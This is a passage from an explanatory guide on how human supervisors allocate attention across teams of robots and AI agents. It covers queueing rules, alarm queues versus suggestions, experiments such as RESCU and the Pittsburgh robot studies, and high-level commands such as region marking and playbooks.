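| C | 4 minutes | 6 units per minute | 1.5 |

If the supervisor takes B first, then C, then A, the agents resume work after 2, 6 and 7 minutes. The total loss is 2 × 4 + 6 × 6 + 7 × 1 = 51 units, the lowest of any order.

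The rule for finding this order is to divide each agent's loss rate by the time it needs and start with the highest result. To see why it works, compare two agents that are next to each other in the queue. Taking C before B makes B wait an extra 4 minutes at 4 units per minute, which costs 16. Taking B before C makes C wait an extra 2 minutes at 6 units per minute, which costs 12. B should therefore go first. In general, one agent should go before another if

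its loss rate × the other's service time > the other's loss rate × its own service time,

which is the same as comparing loss rate divided by service time. Any order that breaks the rule contains two neighbours that the supervisor could swap to reduce the loss. Textbooks on scheduling call this Smith's rule. It assumes that losses build up steadily, that the supervisor knows how long each repair will take and that no new agents join the queue.

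Different agents can be interchangeable under this rule. For example, an agent that needs 2 minutes and loses 4 units per minute ties with one that needs 3 minutes and loses 6 per minute.

The next table gives the total loss for every possible order, and also what each total would be if agent C lost 60 units per minute instead of 6.

| Order | Total loss if C loses 6 per minute | Total loss if C loses 60 per minute |
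|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55 | 433 |
| A, C, B | 59 | 329 |
| B, A, C | 53 | 431 |
| B, C, A | 51 | 375 |
| C, A, B | 57 | 273 |
| C, B, A | 55 | 271 |
| Average | 55 | 352 |

With the original figures, a supervisor who picks at random loses an average of 55 units, only 4 more than with the best order. While the supervisor works out that order, the three agents together lose 11 units per minute, so deliberating for more than 4/11 of a minute, or about 22 seconds, loses more than it saves. Two plausible shortcuts, taking the shortest repair first (A, B, C) and taking the highest loss rate first (C, B, A), both lose 55 units, the same as the average for a random choice.

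If C loses 60 units per minute, the best order saves 81 units compared with a random one. The combined loss rate is now 65 units per minute, so it is worth spending up to about 75 seconds choosing the order. Shortest repair first is now the worst of the six orders. It still minimises total downtime, as in Mau and Dolan's scheduling work, but that is the right goal only if every robot loses the same amount per minute of downtime.

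The supervisor hardly needs those 75 seconds, though. Taking C first and the other two in either order loses an average of 272 units, which saves 80 of the 81 units that a perfect order would save. In this example, quickly checking for one agent in serious trouble helps far more than carefully ranking the rest. The supervisor does not know in advance whether there is such an agent, so the display should make this obvious at a glance.

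These time limits are generous because they are based on the assumption that thinking always produces the best order and that an order given without thinking is random. Supervisors gain less from deliberating if their first impulse is better than chance or their considered choice is less than perfect.

### How well people schedule when they can see the stakes

*A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks* (Sheridan and Tulga, 1978) describes an experiment that comes close to testing whether people choose well when they can see exactly what is at stake. Sheridan and Tulga were interested in pilots who have to manage many automatic systems at once. In the experiment, blocks drifted across a screen towards a deadline. A block's height showed its value and its width showed how much work remained. People worked on one block at a time by holding a cursor level with it,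 which made it shrink. If a block reached the deadline before they had finished, they usually got nothing for it.

There were three rows of blocks, and a new block appeared in each row every 20 seconds on average. Each block needed 5 seconds of work and took 50 seconds to reach the deadline. Three people did 400-second runs under these conditions and then under several others, with one change at a time:

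| Condition | Share of available value gained |
|---|---|
| Normal | 93% |
| Blocks move 2.5 times as fast | 89% |
| Blocks appear more often (every 15 seconds in each row) | 80% |
| Work on each block goes half as fast | 65% |

Halving the speed of work reduced people's scores by less than half. They may have given up the less valuable blocks, although spare time under normal conditions could explain some of the difference.

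Sheridan and Tulga also wrote a program that calculated the best sequence for all the blocks on the screen and recalculated it whenever a new one appeared. At its best settings, it gained only slightly more value than the people. Tulga and Sheridan (1980) reported in *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control* that human choices fit reasonably well with an optimising model that reacted with a delay and gave less weight to the future.

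The program sometimes did slightly better when it gave less weight to the future. For example, an unimportant block may be about to expire while an important one can wait. A program that plans ahead, but only for the blocks it can see, does the unimportant one first because there is time for both. Then a second important block appears, and there is no longer time for both important ones. Sheridan and Tulga concluded that someone who has too much to do and keeps getting new tasks should usually do the most important task first, even if another is closer to its deadline. Planning further ahead makes sense when there is time and few surprises are likely.

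The experiment had only three participants. They did well, but the screen showed them the value and length of every task, so they did not have to investigate anything. Supervisors of robots rarely have that advantage. The experiment therefore suggests that people can choose sensibly among tasks whose differences are visible, even under some time pressure, but it provides little evidence about choices where the differences are hidden.

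Sheridan (1983), in *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management*, also reported that people in Tulga's experiments rated their workload higher as the load increased, for as long as they could keep up. When the load increased further, their ratings fell and their performance got worse, as though they cared less and less. Designers should therefore not take a low rating as a sign that a supervisor is keeping up. A supervisor who has fallen behind might also stop weighing the agents against one another, although the experiments did not test this.

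### Eight robots in a maze

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) cites Sheridan and Tulga's work as evidence that people are often poor schedulers, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a score of 93%. The paper's first experiment is better evidence. It used RESCU, the simulated search-and-rescue maze from the earlier twelve-person study of how to predict team size. Sixteen people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight robots in eight-minute missions. They had to fetch as many of 22 objects as they could, and lost a point for every robot still in the building when time ran out.

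The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of lost robots kept rising with team size, so scores were best with four to six robots. People with eight robots could have scored about as well as they did with six by leaving two outside, but only three people did this. On average, people sent more than six robots into the building in the first minute. They then sent in too many towards the end and spent the last minute ordering some out again without an object, often too late.

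These choices were suboptimal but not arbitrary, because people consistently overestimated how much they could finish in the time left.

The order in which people dealt with the robots left more room for arbitrary choices. Crandall and Cummings (2008) explain in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that nobody gave the participants a set of priorities. Participants developed their own during the practice missions, often saying them aloud, and these priorities varied from person to person. Each participant may have had reasons, but which robot got help first depended partly on who was operating them.

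Some of that disagreement may be justified, because the best choice in the same situation can differ between supervisors. Crandall and colleagues built a computer model of the missions to search for the best priorities, and found that they depended on how quickly a person could do the visual search needed to pick up an object. Someone much faster or slower than average should therefore follow different priorities.

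The display also hid some important differences between robots. The warnings beside robots that needed input did not show how much was at stake, and the warning that a robot might not get out appeared only in the last minute, often too late to act on it.

In the earlier study, Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to work out which robot the person should have helped at each point, then estimated what share of people's choices matched. This share fell as the team grew. People took about 1.7 seconds to choose a robot, regardless of team size.

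A fall in the share of right choices as teams grow is only limited evidence that choices become more arbitrary. If exactly one robot is right, someone picking at random will choose it half the time with two robots and an eighth of the time with eight. The share would therefore fall even if people did no better or worse relative to chance.

### Agents that wait too long

A robot passed over in an arbitrary choice may wait a long time for help. In a test of remote driving, interventions took an average of 161 seconds. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, calculate from this that if four vehicles need help one after another, the last will go unmonitored for over eight minutes. A supervisor who takes two seconds to pick the first vehicle because its label caught their eye may have left a more urgent one until last.

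Neglect can also be deliberate and reasonable. For robots searching earthquake rubble, Nickerson and Skiena suggest that the supervisor could concentrate on those making the most progress and ignore any that get stuck. This works if the robots are expendable and do not block one another. The three people in RESCU did the same when they left surplus robots unused.

Another option is to prevent several agents from needing help at once. If planners know that vehicles have trouble at roundabouts, they can space the vehicles so that only one reaches a roundabout at a time, but this reduces how much the vehicles can do in parallel. In Nickerson and Skiena's simulations, vehicles needed a person's full attention on 30% of the route. The fan-out formula predicted that one person could keep 3.3 vehicles usefully at work, but the simulated figure was only 2.3 when all the vehicles took the same route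 and 2.8 when they took different ones. Spacing also doesn't help with unexpected breakdowns.

When agents compete for attention, warnings influence which ones the supervisor notices. In a second RESCU experiment, the display highlighted the robots that the computer model recommended, and several people said this drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Warnings may also affect when people act. In the air traffic experiment, the two aircraft turned amber after 44 seconds and red, with an alarm, after 74 seconds. About nine out of ten interventions came between those two moments. Controllers would probably have acted around then anyway as the aircraft got closer, so the colours may not fully explain the timing. Still, if every stopped agent triggers the same warning, the supervisor may well respond to agents in the order their warnings appear instead of according to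 what is at stake.

### How to test for arbitrary choices

Few studies measure arbitrariness directly. Most measure the team's results, which don't reliably show whether the choices were arbitrary or carefully considered. A designer can run three tests that measure arbitrariness more directly.

To test whether a supervisor's choices are consistent, a designer can record a moment when several agents were waiting and present it to the same supervisor several times. The designer should disguise the repetitions, as in the air traffic experiment, by changing the layout and mixing in other situations. Changing the order of the list also shows whether the supervisor is choosing by position. The time left in the mission has to stay the same, because it can change which choice is right. In RESCU, sending in another robot was a good idea in the second minute but a poor one in the seventh.

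An inconsistent supervisor is a concern only if the agents differ in what is at stake. A consistent choice can still be arbitrary, as when a supervisor always helps the lowest-numbered agent. Some inconsistency is normal even among experts. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a decision aid gave controllers suggestions, some of which were replays of their own past solutions. The controllers rejected almost 25% of these replays. They may have changed their minds, but they also did not know that the solutions were their own and may have been wary of advice from a machine.

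A designer can test whether a supervisor's choice depends on the stakes by changing them for one agent and keeping everything else the same. If agent C's loss rate rises from 6 to 60 units per minute and the supervisor is no more likely to choose it, the choice does not depend on the stakes. Repeating the test under other conditions helps to find out why. If choices improve when the designer pauses the clock, the supervisor lacked time. If they improve only when the display shows the loss rates, the supervisor could not see the differences before.

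Swamy and colleagues use a formula that can turn this into a number. It assumes that each agent has a score *s* for how useful it would be to help it, and that the supervisor usually, but not always, picks a high one. Adding a sensitivity *k* gives

probability of choosing agent i = exp(k × sᵢ) / (exp(k × s₁) + … + exp(k × sₙ)).

If k is 0, the supervisor is equally likely to choose any agent. With loss rate divided by service time as the score (1, 2 and 1.5 for the three agents in the worked example), the supervisor would choose B, the best one to start with, 33% of the time if k is 0, 51% if k is 1 and 92% if k is 5. A designer can find the k that best fits a supervisor's recorded choices with a small team and again with a large one. A much lower k with the large team would suggest that the supervisor is no longer choosing by the stakes.

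It is important to compare the chosen agent with the others waiting at the time, because an agent that the supervisor passed over may also have needed help badly, just less badly than the chosen one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with a simulated supervisor. A model that learned from choices among four robots by treating each choice as a comparison later picked the robot with the highest true score out of 12 in 79% of cases. A model that treated every passed-over robot as not needing help did so in 32%. In a separate experiment, 12 people managed 12 robots significantly better when the system chose for them, based on their earlier choices among a few robots, than when they chose for themselves.

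One way to test whether people's choices are arbitrary is to calculate how often random choices would have matched the best ones, and how much worse the results would have been. In the second RESCU experiment, 12 people directed eight robots. When they chose freely, about 50% of their choices matched the model's recommendations, compared with about 30% for random selection. Chance was higher than one in eight presumably because several robots often had the same priority. People's choices were therefore less than a third of the way from random selection to full agreement with the model.

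People scored no higher when the system made them follow the recommended priorities. The recommendations were therefore not clearly better than people's own choices, so we can't conclude that most of those choices were arbitrary. The model's predictions failed at first because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average search from 20 seconds to 15.

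Comparing losses avoids some of this difficulty. In the worked example, random selection loses an average of 55 units and the best order loses 51, so a supervisor who loses 52 has captured three quarters of the possible gain. A designer could also compare the supervisor with a queue that takes agents in order of arrival. Such a queue also ignores the stakes, and people choosing freely have beaten it in at least one experiment. A supervisor who does no better than random selection or the queue needs better information, more time or fewer agents if the possible gain is large. If the possible gain is small, the agents are nearly interchangeable and the choice hardly matters.

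## Deciding whether the person or the system picks the next agent

If a supervisor often helps the wrong agent, the system can take over some or all of the choice. Designers have four main options, listed here from least to most constraining:

1. No alarms. The supervisor watches the agents and has to notice problems unaided.
2. An open queue. The display lists every agent that needs help, and the supervisor chooses among them.
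3. A suggestion. The display also recommends one or more agents or actions, which the supervisor can ignore.
4. A forced queue. The display shows one agent at a time, picked by the system, for example the one that has waited longest or the one with the shortest repair.

When three of the six robots in the mine stop, a supervisor without alarms sees three motionless dots on a map. With an open queue, they also see three warnings in a list. A system that suggests which robot to help next might highlight robot 2's warning. With a forced queue, the supervisor sees only robot 2's warning until they have dealt with it.

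Some systems constrain the supervisor even more. Swamy and colleagues built software that switches the supervisor straight to the controls of the robot that person would probably have chosen.

### The supervisor as a server in a queue

Forced queues come from queueing theory, which studies waiting lines, such as customers at a counter. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis treat the robots' requests for help as jobs and the supervisor as the server, who handles one at a time. If the robots can detect and report their own faults, a designer can use standard scheduling methods to decide which job the supervisor gets next.

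The best-known method is shortest job first, which maximises throughput, the number of jobs finished in a given time. Suppose four robots are waiting for repairs that take 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes. A supervisor who starts with the shortest repair and works up has three robots working again after 7 minutes, while one who starts with the longest has none. No other order can have finished more repairs at any point, because the quickest way to finish a given number of repairs is to do the shortest ones.

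This argument assumes that all the jobs are waiting at the start. If requests keep arriving, a 1-minute repair may come in just after the supervisor has begun an 8-minute one. The rule also has little effect if two robots are rarely waiting at the same time.

Shortest job first also does not account for how useful each robot is while it waits. In an example from Sycara and Lewis, a vehicle that has rolled over takes a lot of attention to fix and is useless until then. It would have to wait behind a vehicle that needs less attention and still provides some information.

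Dividing each agent's loss rate by its repair time (Smith's rule) deals with that problem, but it doesn't account for agents that can do other work while they wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that sometimes need an answer from the same person. They prove that once agents have other work to do, no method that scores each agent separately gives the best order in every case.

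Which agent the person should answer first can depend on which others are waiting. Suppose each answer takes the person one minute. Agent X needs only its answer to finish, and each minute until then adds a penalty of 2 units. Agent Y needs an answer and two minutes of other work, which it can do while it waits, and each minute until it finishes adds 5 units. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer X first, because Y still finishes after two minutes and the total penalty is 12 units instead of 14. If a second agent just like Y is also waiting, the person should answer both Ys before X. Answering X first would make one Y finish a minute late, for a total of 27 units instead of 26.

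A computer can make these comparisons much faster than a busy supervisor, which is a good argument for letting the system choose. But the calculation assumes that the person will deal equally well with whichever agent the system picks. The model that Wang and colleagues use accounts for interruptions to the person and the time they take to answer, but not for the effort of switching between unrelated tasks.

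*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes two experiments from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University that tested this assumption, which it calls the attention scheduling hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a system can direct a person's attention to a particular robot without making the person less efficient.

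### Six robots with equal repairs

In both experiments, people directed simulated robots that searched an office building for victims. Each robot followed a planned route by itself until it failed, and the person then had to steer it to its next waypoint, where it could continue alone. People also had to spot victims in small camera pictures, select the robot that had found one, work out where that robot was and which way it was facing, and mark the victim on a map.

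Each person in the first experiment did three 15-minute sessions with six robots: one without alarms, one with an open queue, and one with a forced queue. The open queue was a panel with a tile for every robot, green if it was working and yellow if something was wrong. The forced queue showed failed robots one at a time, in order of arrival, and revealed the next only after the person had fixed the current one or pressed a button to declare it dead. Thirty of the 31 participants provided usable data.

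All the failures were equally hard to repair, so the order did not affect how long the repairs would take. If the attention scheduling hypothesis were true, the two queues should have produced the same results.

| Seconds | Open queue | Order of arrival | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a robot's failure until the person selected it (total) | 933 | 1,120 | 1,210 |
| From a victim coming into view until the person selected that robot | 1,303 | 1,548 | 1,559 |
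| Neglect time | 1,741 | 1,887 | 1,629 |
| From selecting the robot until marking the victim | 17.56 | 16 | 14.91 |

The values in the first three rows exceed the 900 seconds of a session, presumably because they add up times for several robots. Six robots have a combined 5,400 seconds per session. If so, failed robots waited for attention for about 17% of that combined time with the open queue, 21% with the forced queue and 22% without alarms.

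For failures, only the difference between the open queue and no alarms was statistically significant. For victims, the open queue was significantly faster than both alternatives, even though none of the alarms were about victims. The panel probably reduced the time people spent checking robots. The forced queue did not have this benefit, perhaps because people still had to look for failures that it did not show.

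Despite these gains, people searched about the same area, found about as many victims and gave similar NASA-TLX ratings in all three sessions. *Effects of alarms on control of robot teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) had already reported faster detection with all alarms visible, but no difference in area searched or victims found.

The last row of the table is uncertain because the source contradicts itself. Lewis and colleagues treat the time from selecting a robot to marking a victim as an indicator of situation awareness, because the person has to get their bearings first. According to the text of their paper, people were slowest with the open queue and fastest without alarms, but the paper's summary table shows the opposite. The text is probably right, since it includes the actual times and a remark that the pattern is reversed. If so, people who had to watch the robots themselves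 knew better where the robots were, and the open queue's speed came with somewhat poorer awareness. The difference across the three conditions was not significant, though, so this is weak evidence either way.

### Eight robots with unequal repairs

The second experiment gave the forced queue a better chance of helping by putting the shortest repairs first. Thirty people directed eight robots, which could get stuck, respond to commands 2 to 3 seconds late, lose their camera picture, or stop updating their position on the map. The repair order was based on a pretest with ten people, in which map failures took longest to fix, and stuck robots and camera failures were the easiest. Each of the thirty people used this queue, an order-of-arrival queue and an open queue for 15 minutes each. The researchers told them that finding victims was the main task.

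| Average per session | Open queue | Shortest first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong or duplicate marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 | 478 | 583 |
| Distance travelled by the robots (metres) | 321 | 310 | 293 |

People resolved about 8% more failures when short repairs came first than when they handled failures in order of arrival, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who could choose the order themselves resolved at least as many. They may have favoured short repairs too, or chosen an ordinary sequence and worked through it faster. Lewis and colleagues do not report which failures these people preferred.

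People missed the most victims with the open queue. Lewis and colleagues suggest that monitoring the panel and choosing robots distracted people from the camera pictures. Robots that travel further also bring more victims into view, so people may have missed more partly because there were more to miss. The difference in distance was not significant, and the total number of victims found was about the same with all three queues.

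Overall NASA-TLX scores again did not differ, but people scored higher on the frustration scale with the open queue than with either forced queue. With the open queue, supervisors had more freedom and usually did better on repairs, but they also had a list of unsolved problems in view for the whole session.

The researchers have described these results differently over the years. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, concluded that operator attention "can be effectively scheduled". Sycara and Lewis were similarly positive. Lewis and colleagues later wrote, however, that the two experiments failed to confirm the attention scheduling hypothesis.

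Both accounts fit the data because they are based on different standards. Shortest first was never the worst of the three and came close to the best on most measures. Under the hypothesis, though, it should have been better than the open queue, and it was not. A designer can conclude that a well-ordered forced queue does little harm to repairs and may help with another task. The results show no sign of the large gains that Mau and Dolan obtained with simulated supervisors.

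Unreliable alarms did not change how the two queues compared. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared the open queue with shortest first when the alarms were 90% or 50% reliable. Performance was equivalent with the two queues. More reliable alarms helped people resolve failures, but the additional alerts also raised their workload.

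People can get similar results while working in different ways. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unobserved states from a sequence of visible actions. It can help distinguish actions that look alike, such as switching a robot off because it has finished and switching it off because the person has given up on it. The model showed fundamental differences in how people worked with the two queues, although their results with shortest first were stable at both levels of reliability.

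### Why being told which robot to help might not work

Lewis and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing results of forced queues. One is that the person no longer chooses the next robot. Switching between tasks takes time and causes errors, and both effects may be worse when the person didn't choose to switch. A person who chooses the next robot has usually started thinking about its problem before clicking on it. Neither experiment measured this directly.

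Another explanation is lost situation awareness. People who choose freely might move to a nearby robot, where they already recognise the surroundings, while a queue might send them to the other end of the building. Lewis, Chien and colleagues checked this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot a person selected and the previous one.

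In the first experiment, the average distance was 23.1 with the open queue and 22.7 with order of arrival (the paper gives no units). In the second, it was 42.6 with the open queue, 43.0 with shortest first and 45.4 with order of arrival. None of these differences was significant. People who could choose did not stay close to where they had been, so distance can't explain why they did better. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the cause "remains unsolved".

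That rules out only one version of the explanation. A supervisor can remember one robot and forget another that is right beside it in the building. The averages also cover every switch, even those made to mark victims, which may have hidden a difference in the switches that the queue caused.

The system's choice may also conflict with the person's own plan. Suppose the supervisor in the mine wants to finish the eastern tunnel before the robots there run low on power, but the queue keeps presenting robots in the west. The supervisor can comply and abandon the plan, or ignore the queue and lose the benefit of its alarms. Swamy and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since people did better when the system chose for them based on their own earlier choices. But the participants only had to steer robots and had no separate search for victims that a switch could interrupt, so their success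 may have had other causes.

A simpler explanation may be that the forced queues in these experiments mainly deprived people of information. People could still select any robot by clicking on its camera picture, but the queues hid the other alarms. Without knowing how many robots were waiting or what was wrong with them, people could not plan ahead or notice that two robots had the same kind of fault. An experiment could separate the effects of missing information and missing choice by showing every alarm while the system decides which robot the person helps. If people then did as well as with an open queue, the missing information, rather than the lack of choice, would be the problem.

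### Testing priorities in a model first

Before letting a system choose, a designer would like to predict whether its priorities will help. Crandall and colleagues attempted this for the RESCU maze, where people with eight robots had sent too many into the building. Their model of a mission has four parts:

- Interaction: how a robot's state changes while the supervisor is dealing with it, and how long this takes.
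- Neglect: how its state changes while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.
- Switching time: how long the supervisor takes to decide which robot to help next.
- Attention allocation: how likely the supervisor is to choose each robot in a given situation.

A computer can use measurements of all four parts to simulate complete missions and estimate the score. To test different priorities, the researchers replaced only the attention allocation they had observed in the first experiment.

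The researchers divided robots into five states, such as waiting for a goal or making good progress. Robots making good progress always had the lowest priority, which left 24 possible orders for the other four states. Allowing a separate order for each of the eight minutes gives about 110 billion combinations, so they searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and repeatedly mixes and alters them. For teams of eight robots, the best priorities it found should have raised the score by nearly three points, with more than one extra object per mission and less than half as many lost robots.

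Twelve people then tried the priorities with eight robots in three versions of the display. In the manual version, they picked robots from a list with messages about what each one needed. The guided version also highlighted the recommended robots. In the automatic version, the system selected a robot when they clicked "Next", but they could turn off that recommendation and get another robot.

The predicted improvement did not appear. The automatic version had the lowest average score, though the difference was not significant. The researchers attributed this partly to people spending about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in the automatic version than in the manual one, apparently because they sometimes had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not chosen. When the researchers added the longer times to the model, its predictions matched the results.

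The 1.6-second delay for reorientation nearly cancelled the time saved by automatic selection, since people in an earlier RESCU study needed only about 1.7 seconds to choose a robot themselves. Automatic selection could save much more time in a system where choosing takes half a minute.

This is better evidence for lost situation awareness than the distances between robots, because it shows a slowdown in each interaction. But people may have been slower because they knew less about the robot, because they disagreed with the selection, or both. Nine of the twelve did not consider the recommendations ideal or important. Some of the advice was odd, such as replanning routes in the first minute, when people wanted to send robots into the building. Crandall and colleagues could not explain why replanning then would help.

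In the guided version, people's choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time, up from 50% in the manual version. Eight of the twelve participants liked the guided version best. Eight liked the automatic version least, and many were frustrated that they couldn't select the robot they wanted. In Pittsburgh, people found the open queue more frustrating than the forced one, but the forced arrangement there still let them go to any robot through its camera picture, while RESCU made them click through the system's selections.

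Crandall and colleagues concluded that model predictions should "guide rather than dictate" where people direct their attention. The scores alone do not support this, since guided selection was not significantly better than automatic selection. People also rated their workload lower with automatic selection, which could matter on a long shift. The stronger argument for guidance is that the model was fragile. It failed to predict how its own use would change people's behaviour, and a more sensitive mouse wheel was enough to make its estimates less accurate. A person who can ignore bad advice limits the damage when the model is wrong.

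### An agent that advises on what to do next

Later work on suggestions has been more encouraging. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) built software that recommends up to three actions at a time to a person directing six simulated drones in a search for missing people. The person can follow the advice or do something else.

The recommendations are based on how people work. The researchers recorded a small number of missions, then varied the actions in them to create about 1,000 artificial missions, using each person's typical speed and error rate. A machine-learning model used these to estimate how much each action would help over the rest of the mission. RESCU's model, by contrast, searched for the best priorities across a very large range, including some that people found strange.

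Forty people took part in the study. The first group worked without advice and provided the training data. The second group did two 20-minute missions with advice and two without, in either order. With advice, people found 20% more targets and their drones searched 26.2% more of the area. They followed most of the recommendations.

Much of this gain may have come from reminding people to adjust search settings, a useful step they tended to neglect, rather than from choosing the right drone. The software also recommended changes to settings such as flying height or how confident the image recognition had to be before a drone raised an alert. People changed such settings 6.75 times on average with advice and 2.25 times without it. A forced queue of drones would not provide these reminders.

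Afterwards, people thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the software's advice and 6.83 without it. These are opinions, because nobody had directed more than six. The average NASA-TLX score was 57.52 with advice and 58.94 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mental demand was slightly lower with advice (58.23 compared with 60.14) and frustration slightly higher (46.82 compared with 45.97). The software seems to have improved results without adding much workload, but there is little evidence that it reduced workload.

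Where the advice appears on the screen can matter as much as how good it is. In a preliminary test, Barr and colleagues put the drones' alerts and the software's advice in separate tabs. People felt pressure to respond to the alerts and often missed the advice. The researchers then combined the two in one list, using different colours. Even in the final version, people dealt with many alerts without waiting the few seconds the advice took to update.

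### Conditions that favour each option

Working without alarms makes sense when the agents are few and their problems are easy to see, or when the system cannot detect failures reliably. It may also help people keep track of where the agents are. It is a poor choice when the supervisor has a second task. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people who classified objects while supervising a robot found alerts most useful when they were focused on the other task. Software that learned when to send alerts interrupted them less often than a fixed threshold did, and performance improved.

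An open queue is a sensible starting point for most teams of moderate size. It suits supervisors who know things the system does not, such as which tunnel is most likely to contain survivors. The list has to be short enough to read at a glance, and it should show what is at stake for each agent, because an unranked list of identical warnings leaves the choice as arbitrary as before. Designers should also check whether the supervisor's other work suffers, because people in the second Pittsburgh experiment resolved the most failures with the open queue but also overlooked the most victims.

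If the system can estimate priorities but may get them wrong, suggesting the next agent is safer than forcing supervisors to follow a queue. Suggestions are most useful when supervisors have too many agents to compare or tend to forget a certain kind of action. The designer should record how often people follow the suggestions and what happens when they don't. People who accept nearly every suggestion without checking it are in effect following a forced queue, while suggestions that are nearly always ignored only add clutter.

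A forced queue needs stricter conditions. The system has to detect problems reliably and estimate how long each repair will take. Several agents should often be waiting at once, because otherwise there is nothing to schedule, and each problem should be understandable without much history. The supervisor should also have other work that is easier to do when they don't have to watch a list.

Even then, the supervisor should be able to see how many other agents are waiting, skip the one the system picked and go straight to another in an emergency. Agents with long repairs need a maximum waiting time, after which they move to the front of the queue. When an agent comes up, immediately showing its goal, its last instruction and the reason it stopped helps a supervisor who did not choose it catch up quickly.

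## Choosing how high-level the commands should be

A supervisor who directs agents one at a time has to choose repeatedly which one to deal with next, or let a queue choose. A command to the whole team removes many of these choices because software assigns the tasks to individual agents. In the mine, the supervisor could mark the eastern tunnels on the map and let the robots divide them up. Whether this is better than setting six separate routes depends on how much effort it saves and what the supervisor gives up.

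### How effort grows with the team

Sycara and Lewis classify commands by their command complexity, meaning how the supervisor's effort grows as the number of agents grows. The idea comes from computer science, where programmers compare methods by how much longer each takes on a larger problem. There are three classes, and the search of the eastern tunnels can involve all of them:

- **Constant effort, or O(1).** The supervisor draws a line around the tunnels. This takes as long for sixty robots as for six.
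- **Proportional effort, or O(n), where n is the number of agents.** The supervisor sets a route for each robot, so twice as many robots need twice as many routes.
- **More than proportional effort, or O(>n).** Two robots have to push a fallen beam aside together, and the supervisor steers both by hand. A push at one end turns the beam, so the robot at the other end needs a correction, which means the first robot soon needs one too.

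Suppose a supervisor takes 10 seconds to mark a region and 30 seconds to set a route, plus 5 seconds to check each pair of robots for conflicts if the robots depend on one another. Six robots form 15 pairs, and twelve form 66.

| Seconds spent on commands | 3 robots | 6 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking one region | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Setting each route | 90 | 180 | 360 |
| Setting each route and checking every pair | 105 | 255 | 690 |

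Going from six robots to twelve leaves the effort in the first row unchanged, doubles it in the second and multiplies it by 2.7 in the third. Effort can grow even faster than this. Sycara and Lewis set no upper limit on it, and they expect coordinating even a few robots by hand to be extremely difficult.

The table covers only the time spent giving commands. A robot that gets stuck needs individual help, however it got its orders. If each robot needs two minutes of help every half hour, six robots take up 12 of the supervisor's 30 minutes and twelve take up 24. With twelve robots, the supervisor is busy 80% of the time before marking any regions, already above the 70% limit. Constant-effort commands therefore remove the limit on team size only if the agents also rarely need help.

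### What the software needs to know

Robinson and colleagues describe how a region order can work in the CSIRO team's system for the DARPA contest. The operator marks a priority region on the map, and the priority can apply to places inside the region or to any path that crosses it, which is useful when nobody knows how far a tunnel goes. The robots then bid for the available tasks, and each task goes to the robot with the best position and equipment for it. The robots also share their maps, so one can explore a branch that another passed by.

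This saves the supervisor from choosing between two equally suitable robots. It can go wrong when the robots differ in ways that the software's data don't show. For example, if robot 5 has failed but the data still list it as healthy, it might win the task of searching the nearest tunnel and never move, while the other robots stay away because the task is taken.

*NeBula* lists the information that Team CoSTAR's planning software uses to assign tasks:

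- **Robots:** where they are, their health and battery level, and how many detected objects each has recorded.
- **Surroundings:** maps of the shape of the tunnels and of features such as stairs.
- **Mission:** the time left, the results still needed and how much risk is acceptable.
- **Communication:** which robots are in radio range, how long the others have been out of range, and where the radio relays are.

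Underground, much of this information goes out of date once a robot leaves radio range. The supervisor may also know things the software doesn't, for example that the night shift usually takes its break in the side tunnel. They need a way to set priorities based on this knowledge.

Some tasks suit a mixture of the two. Deciding where the CSIRO robots should drop radio relays was too complicated to automate, so the operator had to create each relay task. The robots could then bid for it, and the software picked one.

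### Calling a play

Marking a region works well for a simple goal such as covering an area. For jobs with several stages or roles, *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) proposes an approach based on team sports. When a quarterback in American football names a play, the other players know roughly what to do. Similarly, a supervisor names a play for the machines and adds any limits or details, and planning software fills in the rest.

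The supervisor and the software need a shared model of the tasks, arranged as a hierarchy. For instance, an attack on a ground target consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, and each of these consists of smaller tasks. The supervisor can give instructions at any level of the hierarchy.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, goes through a play called "Airfield Denial" in a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft:

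1. The supervisor picks the play from a choice of three. The shared model already contains its main stages, including an optional attack on air defences.
2. The supervisor specifies the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point by clicking on a map.
3. They choose the aircraft or leave this to the software.
4. They can then press "Finish Plan" or add more detail, such as whether the aircraft should fly in formation. The menus show only options that are still feasible.
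5. The software completes the plan within these limits or reports that it can't, for example because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel.
6. During the mission, another program makes small adjustments to the plan.

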